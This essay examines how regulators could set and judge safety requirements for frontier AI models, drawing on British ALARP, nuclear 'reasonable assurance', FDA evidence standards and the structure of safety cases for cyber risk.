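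HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats this as a presumption in favour of every safety measure. Spending £1 million to prevent five employees from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. HSE has no formula for the cases in between. Its withdrawn chemicals guidance mentioned a suggested limit on costs of ten times the benefit, and valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. On those figures, a company might have to spend up to £16.5 million on a measure expected to save one life.

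Under ALARP, an AI developer would have to explain why it had not taken some further precaution, such as checking the identity of anyone who wanted advanced hacking help. It could not argue that it lacked the money, because HSE ignores a company's ability to pay. It could object that the precaution would stop defenders from finding flaws in their own software. An HSE rule would help the developer here, because when a measure moves risk from one group to another and the hazard is the same, HSE counts the added risk against the measure's benefit.

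### Limits on capability and minimums for safeguards

Developers' safety frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, found them in nine of twelve companies' policies. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" threshold includes the ability to automate a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets". Amazon's threshold covers a model that would let someone with undergraduate-level knowledge discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. The threshold at Magic, a smaller company, covers a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure.

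A model that crosses one of these thresholds can usually still be sold if its safeguards are good enough. The test is then whether the safeguards meet a minimum standard, which tends to be vaguer than the capability limit. OpenAI's policy, for example, calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

xAI did set a number for dangerous biology and chemistry questions. Its model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal test. This is easy to check but hard to connect to harm. At a rate of one in 20, somebody who asked 20 such questions would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, if each question were an independent try. The answer might be useless, or it might be the one that mattered. For cyberattacks, xAI had no such number and relied on its basic refusal policy, because outside assessments had found its models less capable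 than a human professional.

### One model, four requirements

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and the regulator is worried that it will help criminals carry out a major cyberattack. The requirement could take any of these forms, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Form | What the developer must show | Evidence that could satisfy it |
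|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | The chance that somebody uses the model in an attack causing over $1 billion in damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year | Estimates of how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage would follow |
| Marginal risk | Moderately skilled attackers complete at most 10% more test attacks with the model than with tools already on the market | A trial that compares attackers who have the model with similar attackers who do not |
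| Capability or safeguards | The model cannot break into a fully patched corporate network by itself, or its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get such help | Tests of the model without safeguards, or attacks on the safeguards by outside specialists |
| Process | The developer ran the agreed tests, gave outside evaluators 20 working days and fixed every serious fault they reported | Test records and confirmation from the evaluators |

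The 20 days match the minimum access time that the EU Code recommends for evaluation teams, according to Kodama and Chen.

If the model can break into the network but a free rival can do it just as well, the model fails the capability limit but passes the marginal one. It could also fail the absolute limit by being popular, because criminals would use it instead of the rival.

A weaker model might stay within the capability limit because it always fails at one step of the attack. It could still exceed the absolute limit if it has millions of users and some of them are criminals who can do that step themselves. Good safeguards have a similar problem with scale. If they stop 99% of 100,000 attempts per year, 1,000 attempts get through.

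The process requirement is the easiest to verify. But a developer would still pass if evaluators reported that its model was alarmingly capable without identifying any fault to fix. Another developer could fail with a harmless model because its evaluators had only 15 days.

Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, and think later ones should move towards measuring risk directly. That order seems sensible, since capability tests exist and nobody can yet estimate absolute risk very precisely. But a regulator that sets a threshold has to defend it, as a developer would, by saying what level of risk the threshold is meant to achieve.

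### When small additions add up

A limit on marginal risk is appealing because refusing a model that adds nothing to what criminals already have would deprive everyone else of it and prevent little harm. But the limit can fail badly over a series of releases.

Suppose the yearly chance of a major cyberattack is 1 in 1,000, and the regulator approves any model that raises it by no more than 10%. The first model raises the chance to 1.1 in 1,000. Once that model is on the market, it counts as an existing tool, so the regulator measures the next model's increase from this higher figure. If every model raises the chance by the full 10%, it reaches about 2.6 in 1,000 after ten releases and 6.7 in 1,000 after 20, even though the regulator has applied its rule correctly each time.

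Risk does not always grow like this. A model that only matches its rivals adds very little risk, and one that helps defenders repair software could reduce the total. Risk does grow this way when each release is slightly more useful to attackers than the last, as one would expect while models are improving quickly.

One remedy is to fix the baseline. Among the policies METR compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's policy measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline moves. A fixed baseline would detect the gradual rise, but it might eventually rule out nearly every useful model, including one no more dangerous than a product already on sale.

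HSE tells companies to assess the full picture of a risk and not just "a slice of time". A factory owner can do that because it controls the factory, but an AI developer does not control its rivals' releases, so the regulator would have to track the total risk across developers. It could set an overall risk budget and divide it among models, as aviation engineers divide theirs among failure conditions. However, the first applicants might use up the budget, and foreign developers could add to the risk without applying.

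It would probably be more workable to judge each application on marginal risk and compare the total risk every year with its level on a fixed date. If the total passed a ceiling, the regulator could tighten the conditions on every licence. Tighter conditions would not affect model weights that developers had already published.

The EU Code's security rules have a moving baseline. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, exempts a model from the commitment on protection against theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but one reckless release of a more capable model's weights could remove the commitment for every weaker model.

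### Who chooses the number in the EU

Companies that sign the Code promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. The Code does not set an acceptable probability of disaster. Each company defines its own "systemic risk tiers" and explains why using them keeps the risk acceptable.

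For the main risks, including cyberattacks, the company's tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company must also include a safety margin for things such as weak testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that users bypass. But the margin only has to be "appropriate", and the company may express its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". It can revise its tiers if it records what it changed and why.

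So the developer decides whether to set a number and what it should be. Its report to the AI Office must include the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and the office can dispute the reasoning. But the office has no number of its own, so it would be arguing about whether the developer's choice was reasonable.

A fixed number might well have been spurious, given how little anyone knows about these probabilities. But how much risk the public should bear is only partly a technical question. HSE based its limit for large accidents on the industrial installations at Canvey Island. Parliament discussed the reports on them, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. Under the Code, a company makes that judgement about its own product.

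### Who benefits from a vague requirement

A vague requirement helps the side that does not have the burden of proof. Suppose a model breaks into six of ten test networks, and experts disagree about whether those networks were "reasonably hardened", the standard in OpenAI's threshold. The disagreement keeps the model off the market if the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, but allows its release if the government has to show that the model is above it.

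In the EU, a developer doesn't have to wait for approval, so the vagueness of "acceptable" mostly helps the developer at the time of release. The developer may regret relying on that vagueness if the Commission later interprets the word more strictly than the developer did.

"Reasonably practicable" is vague too, but British law resolves doubtful cases against the company. Inspectors also settle most cases by looking at established good practice, and frontier AI has little of it. Before receiving its first application, an AI regulator could partly make up for this lack by publishing worked examples of test results that would pass and test results that would fail.

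## How strong the proof has to be

An official can still doubt whether a developer has met a safety requirement, even a precise one. For example, a developer might have to show that its model cannot break into a fully patched corporate network, and the official might be about 80% sure that it cannot after reviewing the evidence. Whether 80% is enough depends on the standard of proof, which is how convinced the official must be to accept a claim as proven.

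### A strict limit with a lax standard

Suppose the law says that a model's chance of causing 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year, but the official only has to find it more likely than not that the model meets this limit. The official thinks there is a 60% chance that it does. If it does not, because of an undiscovered flaw in its safeguards, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 per year. The official has to approve the model, even though the overall risk is about 1 in 2,500 per year (40% of 1 in 1,000), or 4,000 times the legal limit.

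Another country might set a limit 100 times looser, at 1 in 100,000, but demand 99% confidence. If a model is exactly at that limit and has a 1% chance of the same hidden flaw, its overall risk is about 1 in 50,000. In this example, the second law allows only a twentieth of the risk that the first one does, despite its looser limit.

The standard of proof also has to apply to the conclusion of a safety case, not just to each claim in it. If a case needs four independent claims to be true, and each is 80% likely, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. An official who asked only whether each claim was more likely than not to be true would approve this case, even though at least one of the claims is probably false.

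### The legal scale

American law has three main standards:

- Preponderance of the evidence: the claim is more likely true than false. This is the usual standard in civil cases.
- Clear and convincing evidence: the claim is highly probable.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: the standard for a criminal conviction.

Preponderance means anything over 50%. Lawyers sometimes put the other two at roughly 75% and at 90% or more, but courts generally avoid numbers.

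The Supreme Court explained the middle standard in Addington v. Texas (1979), a case about committing a person to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court thought preponderance too weak, because a mistaken commitment would hurt the patient much more than a mistaken release would hurt the state. But it did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain for the state to meet that standard reliably. An AI regulator would also be working with immature science, and one kind of mistake would do much more harm than the other. However, the Court was protecting an individual from the state, while an AI developer would be asking the state for permission.

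If an American licensing statute did not specify a standard of proof, a developer in a formal hearing would probably face the lowest of the three, preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court held in Steadman v. SEC (1981) that this standard applies in formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress can choose a stricter standard, but it has to say so.

### "Reasonable assurance" in nuclear power

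Nuclear regulators use a standard that is not on this scale, "reasonable assurance". The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor have read this as requiring reasonable assurance. The Supreme Court accepted that reading in 1961. Opponents of two nuclear plants later argued that "reasonable assurance" should mean near certainty, or at least a fixed percentage.

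At North Anna in Virginia, excavation for two reactors exposed a geological fault. Under the siting rules, the fault mattered if it was "capable", which could mean that it had moved at least once in the past 35,000 years or repeatedly in the past 500,000. The power company's best evidence was saprolite, a soft, weathered rock that had formed across the fault. Any later movement would have damaged the saprolite, and no damage was visible under a microscope. Even the most cautious dating method put the saprolite's age at more than 500,000 years.

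A local environmental group argued that the company had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the fault was not capable. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976). The court said that the regulations would have stated the criminal standard clearly if they had been intended to impose it, and that a rule against "undue risk" allows some risk. In an earlier nuclear case, the D.C. Circuit (1975) had quoted the Commission's own statement that it did not claim "assurance" as an absolute.

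In North Anna, the D.C. Circuit did not settle which lower standard applied. The Commission's licensing board had equated reasonable assurance with "a clear preponderance of the evidence". Its appeal board thought the saprolite would satisfy any standard, and the court agreed, adding that the company had proved its point beyond reasonable doubt. The ruling is therefore good authority that reasonable assurance is not certainty, but it is little help with an application whose evidence is weaker.

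The evidence was less conclusive at Oyster Creek, a New Jersey plant whose operator, AmerGen, wanted to run it for another 20 years. The steel shell around the reactor had corroded in the 1980s, when damp sand lay against it. Workers had since removed the sand and coated the steel with epoxy. The shell had to withstand twice the stress expected in a postulated accident, which required an average thickness of at least 0.736 inch. The licensing board put the available thickness at 0.800 inch, a margin of 0.064 inch, and found that the shell would lose at most 0.014 inch in the four years between ultrasonic tests.

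Citizens' groups argued that AmerGen needed 95% confidence that the shell was thick enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed, ruling that reasonable assurance does not equal a 95% "(or any other percent)" confidence level (*In the Matter of AmerGen Energy Company, LLC*, 2009). Reasonable assurance depends on technical judgment and on compliance with the regulations, which AmerGen had to show by a preponderance of the evidence. The Third Circuit later upheld the licence renewal, as Courthouse News reported.

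So Oyster Creek is a real example of a strict limit with a fairly lax standard of proof. The combination was defensible because the limit had spare strength built in. The board had thought further corrosion unlikely, partly because of the epoxy coating. But an inspection in late 2008 found a rust stain and a blister in it. AmerGen calculated that the steel under the blister had lost 0.0034 inch, about a twentieth of the margin. The coating was less reliable than the board had assumed, but the plant still met its limits.

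Steel also thins slowly, so a test every four years can catch a mistake before the shell becomes unsafe. An AI regulator would have much less protection from its own mistakes. Somebody may discover a way around a model's safeguards in an afternoon, and nobody knows what safety margin in a model would be equivalent to making a shell twice as strong as it needs to be. This is a reason to demand more confidence from an AI developer than the Commission demanded from AmerGen.

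The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also required AmerGen's opponents to produce enough evidence to support each objection before AmerGen had to answer it, although AmerGen had the ultimate burden of proof. For example, the opponents pointed out that a trough for catching leaking water had deteriorated in the past, and argued that AmerGen had to prove it would not deteriorate again. The Commission held that past deterioration alone was not enough to require an answer. If an AI regulator copied this rule, outside critics without access to the model would rarely have enough evidence to raise an objection, and the preponderance standard would be easier for a developer to meet than it sounds.

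*Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a law journal article, says that compliance with the Commission's regulations creates a presumption of reasonable assurance, which lasts unless someone can point to circumstances that cast doubt on it. The phrase "reasonable assurance" therefore gets much of its meaning from detailed rules about reactors. An AI regulator could borrow the phrase, but without similar rules, far more would depend on the judgment of individual officials.

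### "Substantial evidence" for medicines

American drug law specifies a kind of evidence instead of a degree of confidence. A company must provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Courts use the same phrase for a more lenient test when they review an agency's findings. FDA regulations list what makes a study adequate: a clear protocol, a suitable control group, steps to limit bias in assigning patients and judging results, reliable measurements and a sound analysis. The purpose is to separate the drug's effect from a placebo effect or natural recovery, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

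Congress introduced this requirement in 1962, and the FDA interpreted it to mean two trials, as STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* recounts. The reason was partly statistical. Under the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000.

Since 1997, the law has also allowed the FDA to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as laboratory findings about how the drug works or results from similar drugs. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders made this the default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argued that the two-trial rule suited a time when companies tested substances without understanding what they did. A second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million, and repeating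 a badly designed trial does not fix the design. Their example was imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and its effect later showed up in national death rates.

In June, the FDA published the detailed policy as a draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft is non-binding, and the statutory standard has not changed. It makes the statistical threshold depend on how likely it was, before the trial, that the drug would work. The usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient for a single trial if that probability was low, and the FDA may accept a weaker result if it was high.

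Some invented numbers show why the starting probability matters. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects 80% of the drugs that work:

| | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of passing drugs that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 80 | about 22 | 22% |
| Two trials | 64 | fewer than 1 | under 1% |
| One trial, if 500 of the 1,000 drugs work | 400 | about 12 | 3% |

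So a 2.5% error rate can leave an official 97% sure or only 78% sure that a drug works. The second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs, but also 16 that would have helped patients.

*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency developed and announced the new policy. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that Prasad and Makary cited no evidence for the surge in drug development they predicted. These complaints are fair, but they do not show that one good trial is too few. Single trials already supported most approvals of cancer drugs. Arnold & Porter notes that the new default may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial, so changing how much evidence a company needs can also change who has to argue for more.

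Prasad and Makary would still consider a second study if a drug's mechanism was unclear or if the trial measured a surrogate (a stand-in for the outcome that matters). Both exceptions apply to frontier models, because nobody can trace in detail why a model refuses one dangerous request and answers another, and a test score is only a stand-in for real-world harm. By the FDA's reasoning, an AI regulator should be reluctant to rely on a single study, even a well-run one.

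The comparison is limited because "substantial evidence" concerns whether a drug works, and the FDA assesses safety separately. A drug company must find an effect, which a trial that is too small will probably miss, whereas an AI developer usually hopes to find nothing, so a test that is too small helps it. The drug standard would be equally demanding for AI only if the regulator assumed the model was dangerous and required the developer to disprove it.

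### Weighing the two mistakes

The table of drug trials shows that a stricter standard stops more bad products but also more good ones. To choose a standard, a regulator has to compare the harm of approving a bad product with the harm of rejecting a good one.

Let *L* be the loss from approving an unsafe model and *D* the loss from refusing or delaying a safe one. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is unsafe. If the regulator approves it, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If the regulator refuses, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Approval is better when

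*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *D*

Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives *p* × (*L* + *D*) < *D*, and therefore

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so *D* can be set at 1:

| Loss from approving an unsafe model (*L*), if *D* = 1 | Highest acceptable chance that the model is unsafe | How sure the official must be that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
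| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The top row corresponds to the preponderance standard, which makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad. That may be about right for a contract dispute, where a wrong verdict takes from one side what it gives the other, but it is hard to defend for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

*L* is the average loss from an unsafe model, not the worst possible one. Suppose that delaying a safe model would cost the public $1 billion, and that an unsafe one would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Then *L* is $10 billion, and the regulator should approve the model if the chance that it is unsafe is below about 9%. If an unsafe model had a 1 in 10 chance of causing the disaster, the limit would fall to about 1%.

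The rule also assumes that the regulator must grant or refuse the license now. If another month of testing would settle the matter cheaply, asking for more evidence could be better than doing either.

### The same reasoning applied to drug trials

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, applied this kind of reasoning to clinical trials. They looked for the trial design with the least expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. They estimated the relative size of these harms from American data on the burden of each disease. A single 2.5% threshold treats every disease alike, but rejecting an effective drug does far more harm if the patients are dying and have no other treatment.

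The best threshold differed greatly between diseases. A working-paper version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, put it at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, about 11 times the usual 2.5%. At that threshold, a drug with no effect would pass more than a quarter of the time, but by the paper's estimate, the benefit of missing fewer effective drugs outweighs that harm. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was below 2.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

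These percentages are different from *p*, which is the chance that a product is bad given all the evidence. The 27.9% is the chance that an ineffective drug passes its trial. The invented drug trials showed that these two chances can be very different.

The study is a reason not to use one standard of proof for every AI model. It could also justify a lower standard where people would die because of a delay, such as for a model that helps hospitals diagnose a deadly disease. However, the threshold for pancreatic cancer is lenient because the people who take the risk are also those who might benefit, which is often untrue of a general-purpose model.

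### Unknown losses and guessed probabilities

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the formula gives a limit of zero, and no evidence could ever get a model approved. But delay might also carry a tiny chance of extinction, if the delayed model would have helped to stop a pandemic. Both losses are then infinite, and the formula gives no answer.

A regulator could avoid this by choosing a finite number. At HSE's figure of £1.65 million per death, the lives of 8 billion people come to roughly £13 quadrillion, leaving out future generations. If delay cost £1 billion, the regulator could approve a model only if the chance that it would kill everyone was below about 1 in 13 million. No test could show directly that the chance was that low.

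Even for smaller disasters, people will disagree about the losses. Suppose two officials both think there is a 5% chance that a model is unsafe. One thinks that wrongly approving it would be 9 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, and the other thinks 99 times. The first should approve the model and the second should refuse it. The formula cannot settle this, but it shows that they disagree about values and not about the test results. It can also be used to infer how a regulator weighs the losses from the decisions it makes. A regulator that approves a model despite a 5% chance that it is unsafe has in effect decided that the loss from a wrong approval is at most 19 times the loss from a wrong refusal. If it then refuses a similar model with a 2% chance of being unsafe, it ought to explain the difference.

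The probabilities may be little better than guesses. If the limit is 1% and two experts estimate the risk at 0.5% and 5%, the decision depends on which expert the official believes, and neither is likely to have a track record of predicting AI disasters. This objection seems more damaging than the one about infinite losses, because it applies to nearly every decision. The formula is still useful when every serious estimate is on the same side of the limit, but otherwise a calculation to two decimal places would only hide the disagreement.

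Finally, the formula adds up losses that fall on different people. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model and may live in another country, yet the formula counts a dollar of damage to them the same as a dollar of lost revenue. A regulator could reasonably give more weight to losses suffered by people who never agreed to the risk.

Officials also have their own losses to worry about. FEE's opinion piece *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA is too cautious because the patients who die waiting for a drug are hard to identify. An AI regulator might face the opposite pressure if years passed without a disaster, because developers would complain about every delay and nobody could point to a victim of a model the regulator had approved too easily.

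For these reasons, the formula is probably better for writing a law than for deciding a single application. Legislators could use rough ratios to choose a standard for each class of model, such as preponderance of the evidence for a modest update and clear and convincing evidence for a model that could plausibly cause mass casualties. The official would then apply a standard that courts already know how to interpret, without having to quantify the harm of a catastrophe.

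### California's change of wording

In 2024, California nearly enacted a standard for frontier models, though without a licensing requirement. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, at first required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. That August, after objections from the industry, legislators replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care" to prevent such risks.

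Reasonable assurance applies to the developer's conclusion that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk. The developer would have needed good enough grounds to believe that conclusion. The nuclear cases suggest that it would not have needed certainty, or even 95% confidence, but those cases would not have bound a California court.

Reasonable care comes from negligence law and concerns conduct: a developer must do what a sensible developer would have done in the same position. Suppose a company runs the best tests in the industry, but everybody knows they are too weak to rule out help with a biological weapon. The company has arguably taken reasonable care, at least if sensible developers would release a model on such evidence. It does not have reasonable assurance, because its evidence cannot support the conclusion. Under the original wording, it would have faced pressure to add safeguards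 or wait.

As well as lowering the standard of proof, the amendment therefore changed what the developer had to show, from a claim about the model's risk to one about the developer's behaviour. This made the duty more familiar to judges and easier for companies to plan around, but it also made the duty depend on what other developers do. American courts can find a whole industry careless, but proving that is harder than proving that one company fell behind its rivals.

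Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 despite its softer wording, objecting mainly that it selected models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. He also commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which emphasised transparency, as CSIS recounts. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, makes neither standard a condition of release, and no California official has to decide whether a model is safe.

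## How a reviewer tests a safety argument

An official who had to decide whether a model is safe would start with a file the developer wrote to get a licence. The official could judge it best by taking the argument apart, looking for reasons each part might be false, checking the facts, and then deciding whether the remaining doubts matter. Reading the file through and asking whether it sounds convincing is a poor test, because a good writer can make weak evidence sound convincing.

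Suppose a developer wants to offer a mid-range model through an online service, and argues that the model is too weak to give meaningful help with a serious cyberattack, even with its safeguards switched off. This is called an "inability" argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could make one. The example follows that template, with invented test results.

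An inability argument would probably fail for the strongest models of 2026. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks, far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits. The developer of such a model would have to argue instead that its safeguards work, or that the model would not use its abilities for harm. The reviewer would test either argument with the same steps.

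### Completeness and scope

The reviewer first checks whether the file covers what the developer wants to do. A case written for an online service, which the developer can switch off, would not justify publishing the model's weights. The file should also identify which version of the model the developer tested and which tools that version had, because the version on sale may differ.

The cyber argument is also only part of a full safety case. The developer would need separate arguments about biological weapons and loss of control, and a reason to think that the acceptable risks in each area add up to an acceptable total.

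The cyber argument also has a gap. The template measures whether a model makes an attacker more skilled, but Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also make attacks larger or more frequent. A gang that already knows how to break into hospitals might use the model to attack ten times as many, and a test of skill would miss this. The reviewer could treat the existing argument as a claim about skill only and ask for a separate one about the volume of attacks.

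### Claims, arguments and evidence

The claim that "the model cannot give meaningful help" is too broad to test directly, so the developer has to break it into smaller claims. The template separates known kinds of attack from new ones.

For known kinds of risk, the developer chooses scenarios that combine an attacker, a method and a target, starting with the easiest scenarios that could cause serious harm. For example, a technical person with no security training might use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model cannot raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer infers that harder attacks are unlikely to be a concern. The reviewer should be wary of this inference, because a model that is useless to a novice could still save an expert a lot of time.

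Nobody can run the test on a real power station, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Suppose novices using the model solve an average of 5 of 40 exercises, and apprentices without it solve 14. These scores are the evidence, but most of the doubt is usually about the argument that connects them to what would happen at a power station.

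A developer cannot write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on plans to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this part of the template goes from evidence to a claim with no argument between them. The objection seems right, since having a monitoring plan is no reason to think the monitoring would be fast enough.

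In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) fill in some of the missing argument. In their version, the developer claims that it would detect any new kind of attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and switch the model off within one more, seven days in total. The developer still has to show that a new kind of attack could not do serious harm in that time.

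Once the claims are written out, the reviewer can check whether words change meaning between them. Barrett and colleagues give an example in which "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the main claims than in the supporting claims. In the cyber case, "no meaningful help" sounds like almost no help, but the test only shows that novices did worse than apprentices. A novice who went from solving 1 exercise to solving 5 would have had quite a lot of help.

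### What would make each claim false

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, or the step from the evidence to the claim. "The tests might be wrong" is too vague, because nobody could investigate it. Here are the five main claims in the example, with one defeater for each:

| Claim | Defeater | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios: the developer tested the easiest routes to a serious attack | Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list may omit one | A national cybersecurity agency compares the list with classified reports |
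| Tasks: the exercises resemble a real attack | The developer may have picked exercises that the model does badly on | Outside specialists choose the exercises |
| Pass mark: a score below the apprentices' means no meaningful help | The novices in the trial may have given up sooner than criminals would | A new trial with more time and large prizes |
| Full ability: the tests drew out everything the model can do | Attackers may have better data for training the model than the testers had | A limit set well below the apprentices' score |
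| Response: the developer would switch the model off within a week of a new kind of attack | Switching it off would cost the developer money, so it may delay | A licence condition that lets the regulator order a shutdown, with regular rehearsals |

Goemans and colleagues raise the defeaters in their discussion of the template. They leave the shutdown problem for the developer to solve, so the licence condition is only one possible remedy.

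Some of these remedies only reduce the doubt. Testers will never know what private data a foreign intelligence service has, so the developer might set its limit at 7 exercises instead of 14. The novices' score of 5 is below that limit, but whether the margin is wide enough is a matter of judgment.

A reviewer with limited time should start with defeaters that are likely to be true, easy to check and damaging to the case, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. A specialist could probably tell in a few days whether the exercises were unusually hard, whereas a new trial with human volunteers might take months. If the exercises were badly chosen, repeating the trial with them would be pointless.

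Lists of defeaters tend to contain the problems that people already worry about. A reviewer can find others with a "pre-mortem", which means assuming that the safety case has failed and asking for the most likely reason. For instance, the reviewer might suppose that a year after release, a novice has used the model to shut down a water company. Perhaps the novice paid an expert to help with the one step that the model could not do, which none of the five defeaters covers.

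### Checking the evidence

A reviewer who reads only the developer's summary can find errors in its reasoning but not in its facts. Goemans and colleagues therefore want independent reviewers to see the transcripts of individual test runs. The reviewer could also repeat some of the exercises, ask for results that the developer left out, and interview staff separately.

Suppose the transcripts show that the testing software cut off several sessions early, and a rerun raises the novices' average from 5 to 6, still below the limit of 7. But the reviewer has learned that nobody at the company looked closely at the failed sessions, which is a reason to check its other evidence more carefully. Even a perfect rerun of the 40 exercises might miss an ability that the model shows only rarely.

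Feakins and colleagues think reviewers need more than test results. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. Someone reviewing an AI model could likewise ask whether the developer trained it on hacking techniques, and how the developer responded when dangerous skills began to appear. Records of these decisions would help, although probably less than in aviation, because nobody can trace a model's abilities back to design decisions as precisely as engineers can explain how a wing carries weight.

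### What happens when doubts add up

Suppose the reviewer ends up 95% sure of each of the five claims. If the claims are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives about a 77% chance that all five are true. That is below the 90% the official needs if a wrong approval would be nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. The official would have to be about 98% sure of each claim to reach 90% overall.

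The 77% measures how far the official can rely on this argument, which is not quite the same as the probability that the model is safe. If the developer chose poor exercises, the argument would be bad, but the model could still be harmless.

Independence is a strong assumption here, because the same people probably worked on all five claims. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the team was so careless that every claim is false, and that each claim otherwise has a 1% chance of being false for reasons of its own. Each one is still about 95% likely to be true, but the chance that all five are true is now about 91%:

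| How the claims are related | Chance that all five are true |
|---|---|
| At most one of them can be false | 75% |
| Independent | 77% |
| Mostly affected by one shared cause | about 91% |
| All true or all false together | 95% |

Dependence has the opposite effect when one argument is a backup for another. Suppose a developer has two arguments that its model is harmless, each 90% likely to be sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. If a fault in the same software could undermine both, the chance may be little better than 90%. The reviewer therefore has to know what the claims have in common before combining their probabilities.

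In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, a reviewer checks an argument's logic before calculating how much confidence it deserves. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the conclusion. A reviewer who did not know whether the exercises were fair could not compensate with high confidence in the other four claims. The developer has to answer each defeater or show that what remains of it is minor enough to accept.

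The reviewer estimates confidence in the argument only after that, either by multiplying the confidence in each claim or by adding up the doubts. Five doubts of 5% add up to 25%, which leaves 75% confidence. This is the lowest possible figure however the claims are related, so adding is the safer choice when nobody knows how they are related. Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume the claims are independent, but adding doesn't require that assumption.

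Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on the seven-day response plan. For illustration, they assumed that the developer had a 60% chance of detecting attacks in time, 90% of revising the safety case in time and 80% of switching the model off in time. After they also allowed for doubts about the reasoning, multiplying the probabilities gave about 20% confidence in the plan, and adding up the doubts gave zero. To be 95% sure of the plan, a reviewer would need to be about 99.3% sure of each of its seven components, and the plan is a small part of the full argument.

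The inputs are hard to estimate too. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model, how likely various defeaters were to be true. The panel's estimates were 67% that commercial incentives would discourage a shutdown and 73% that attackers' private data would undermine the tests. The answers varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise, but copies of one model can easily share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

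In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They changed the inventors' examples and found that every method could produce implausible results. Most of the inventors had supported their methods with an example that gave a sensible answer, not with an experiment. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

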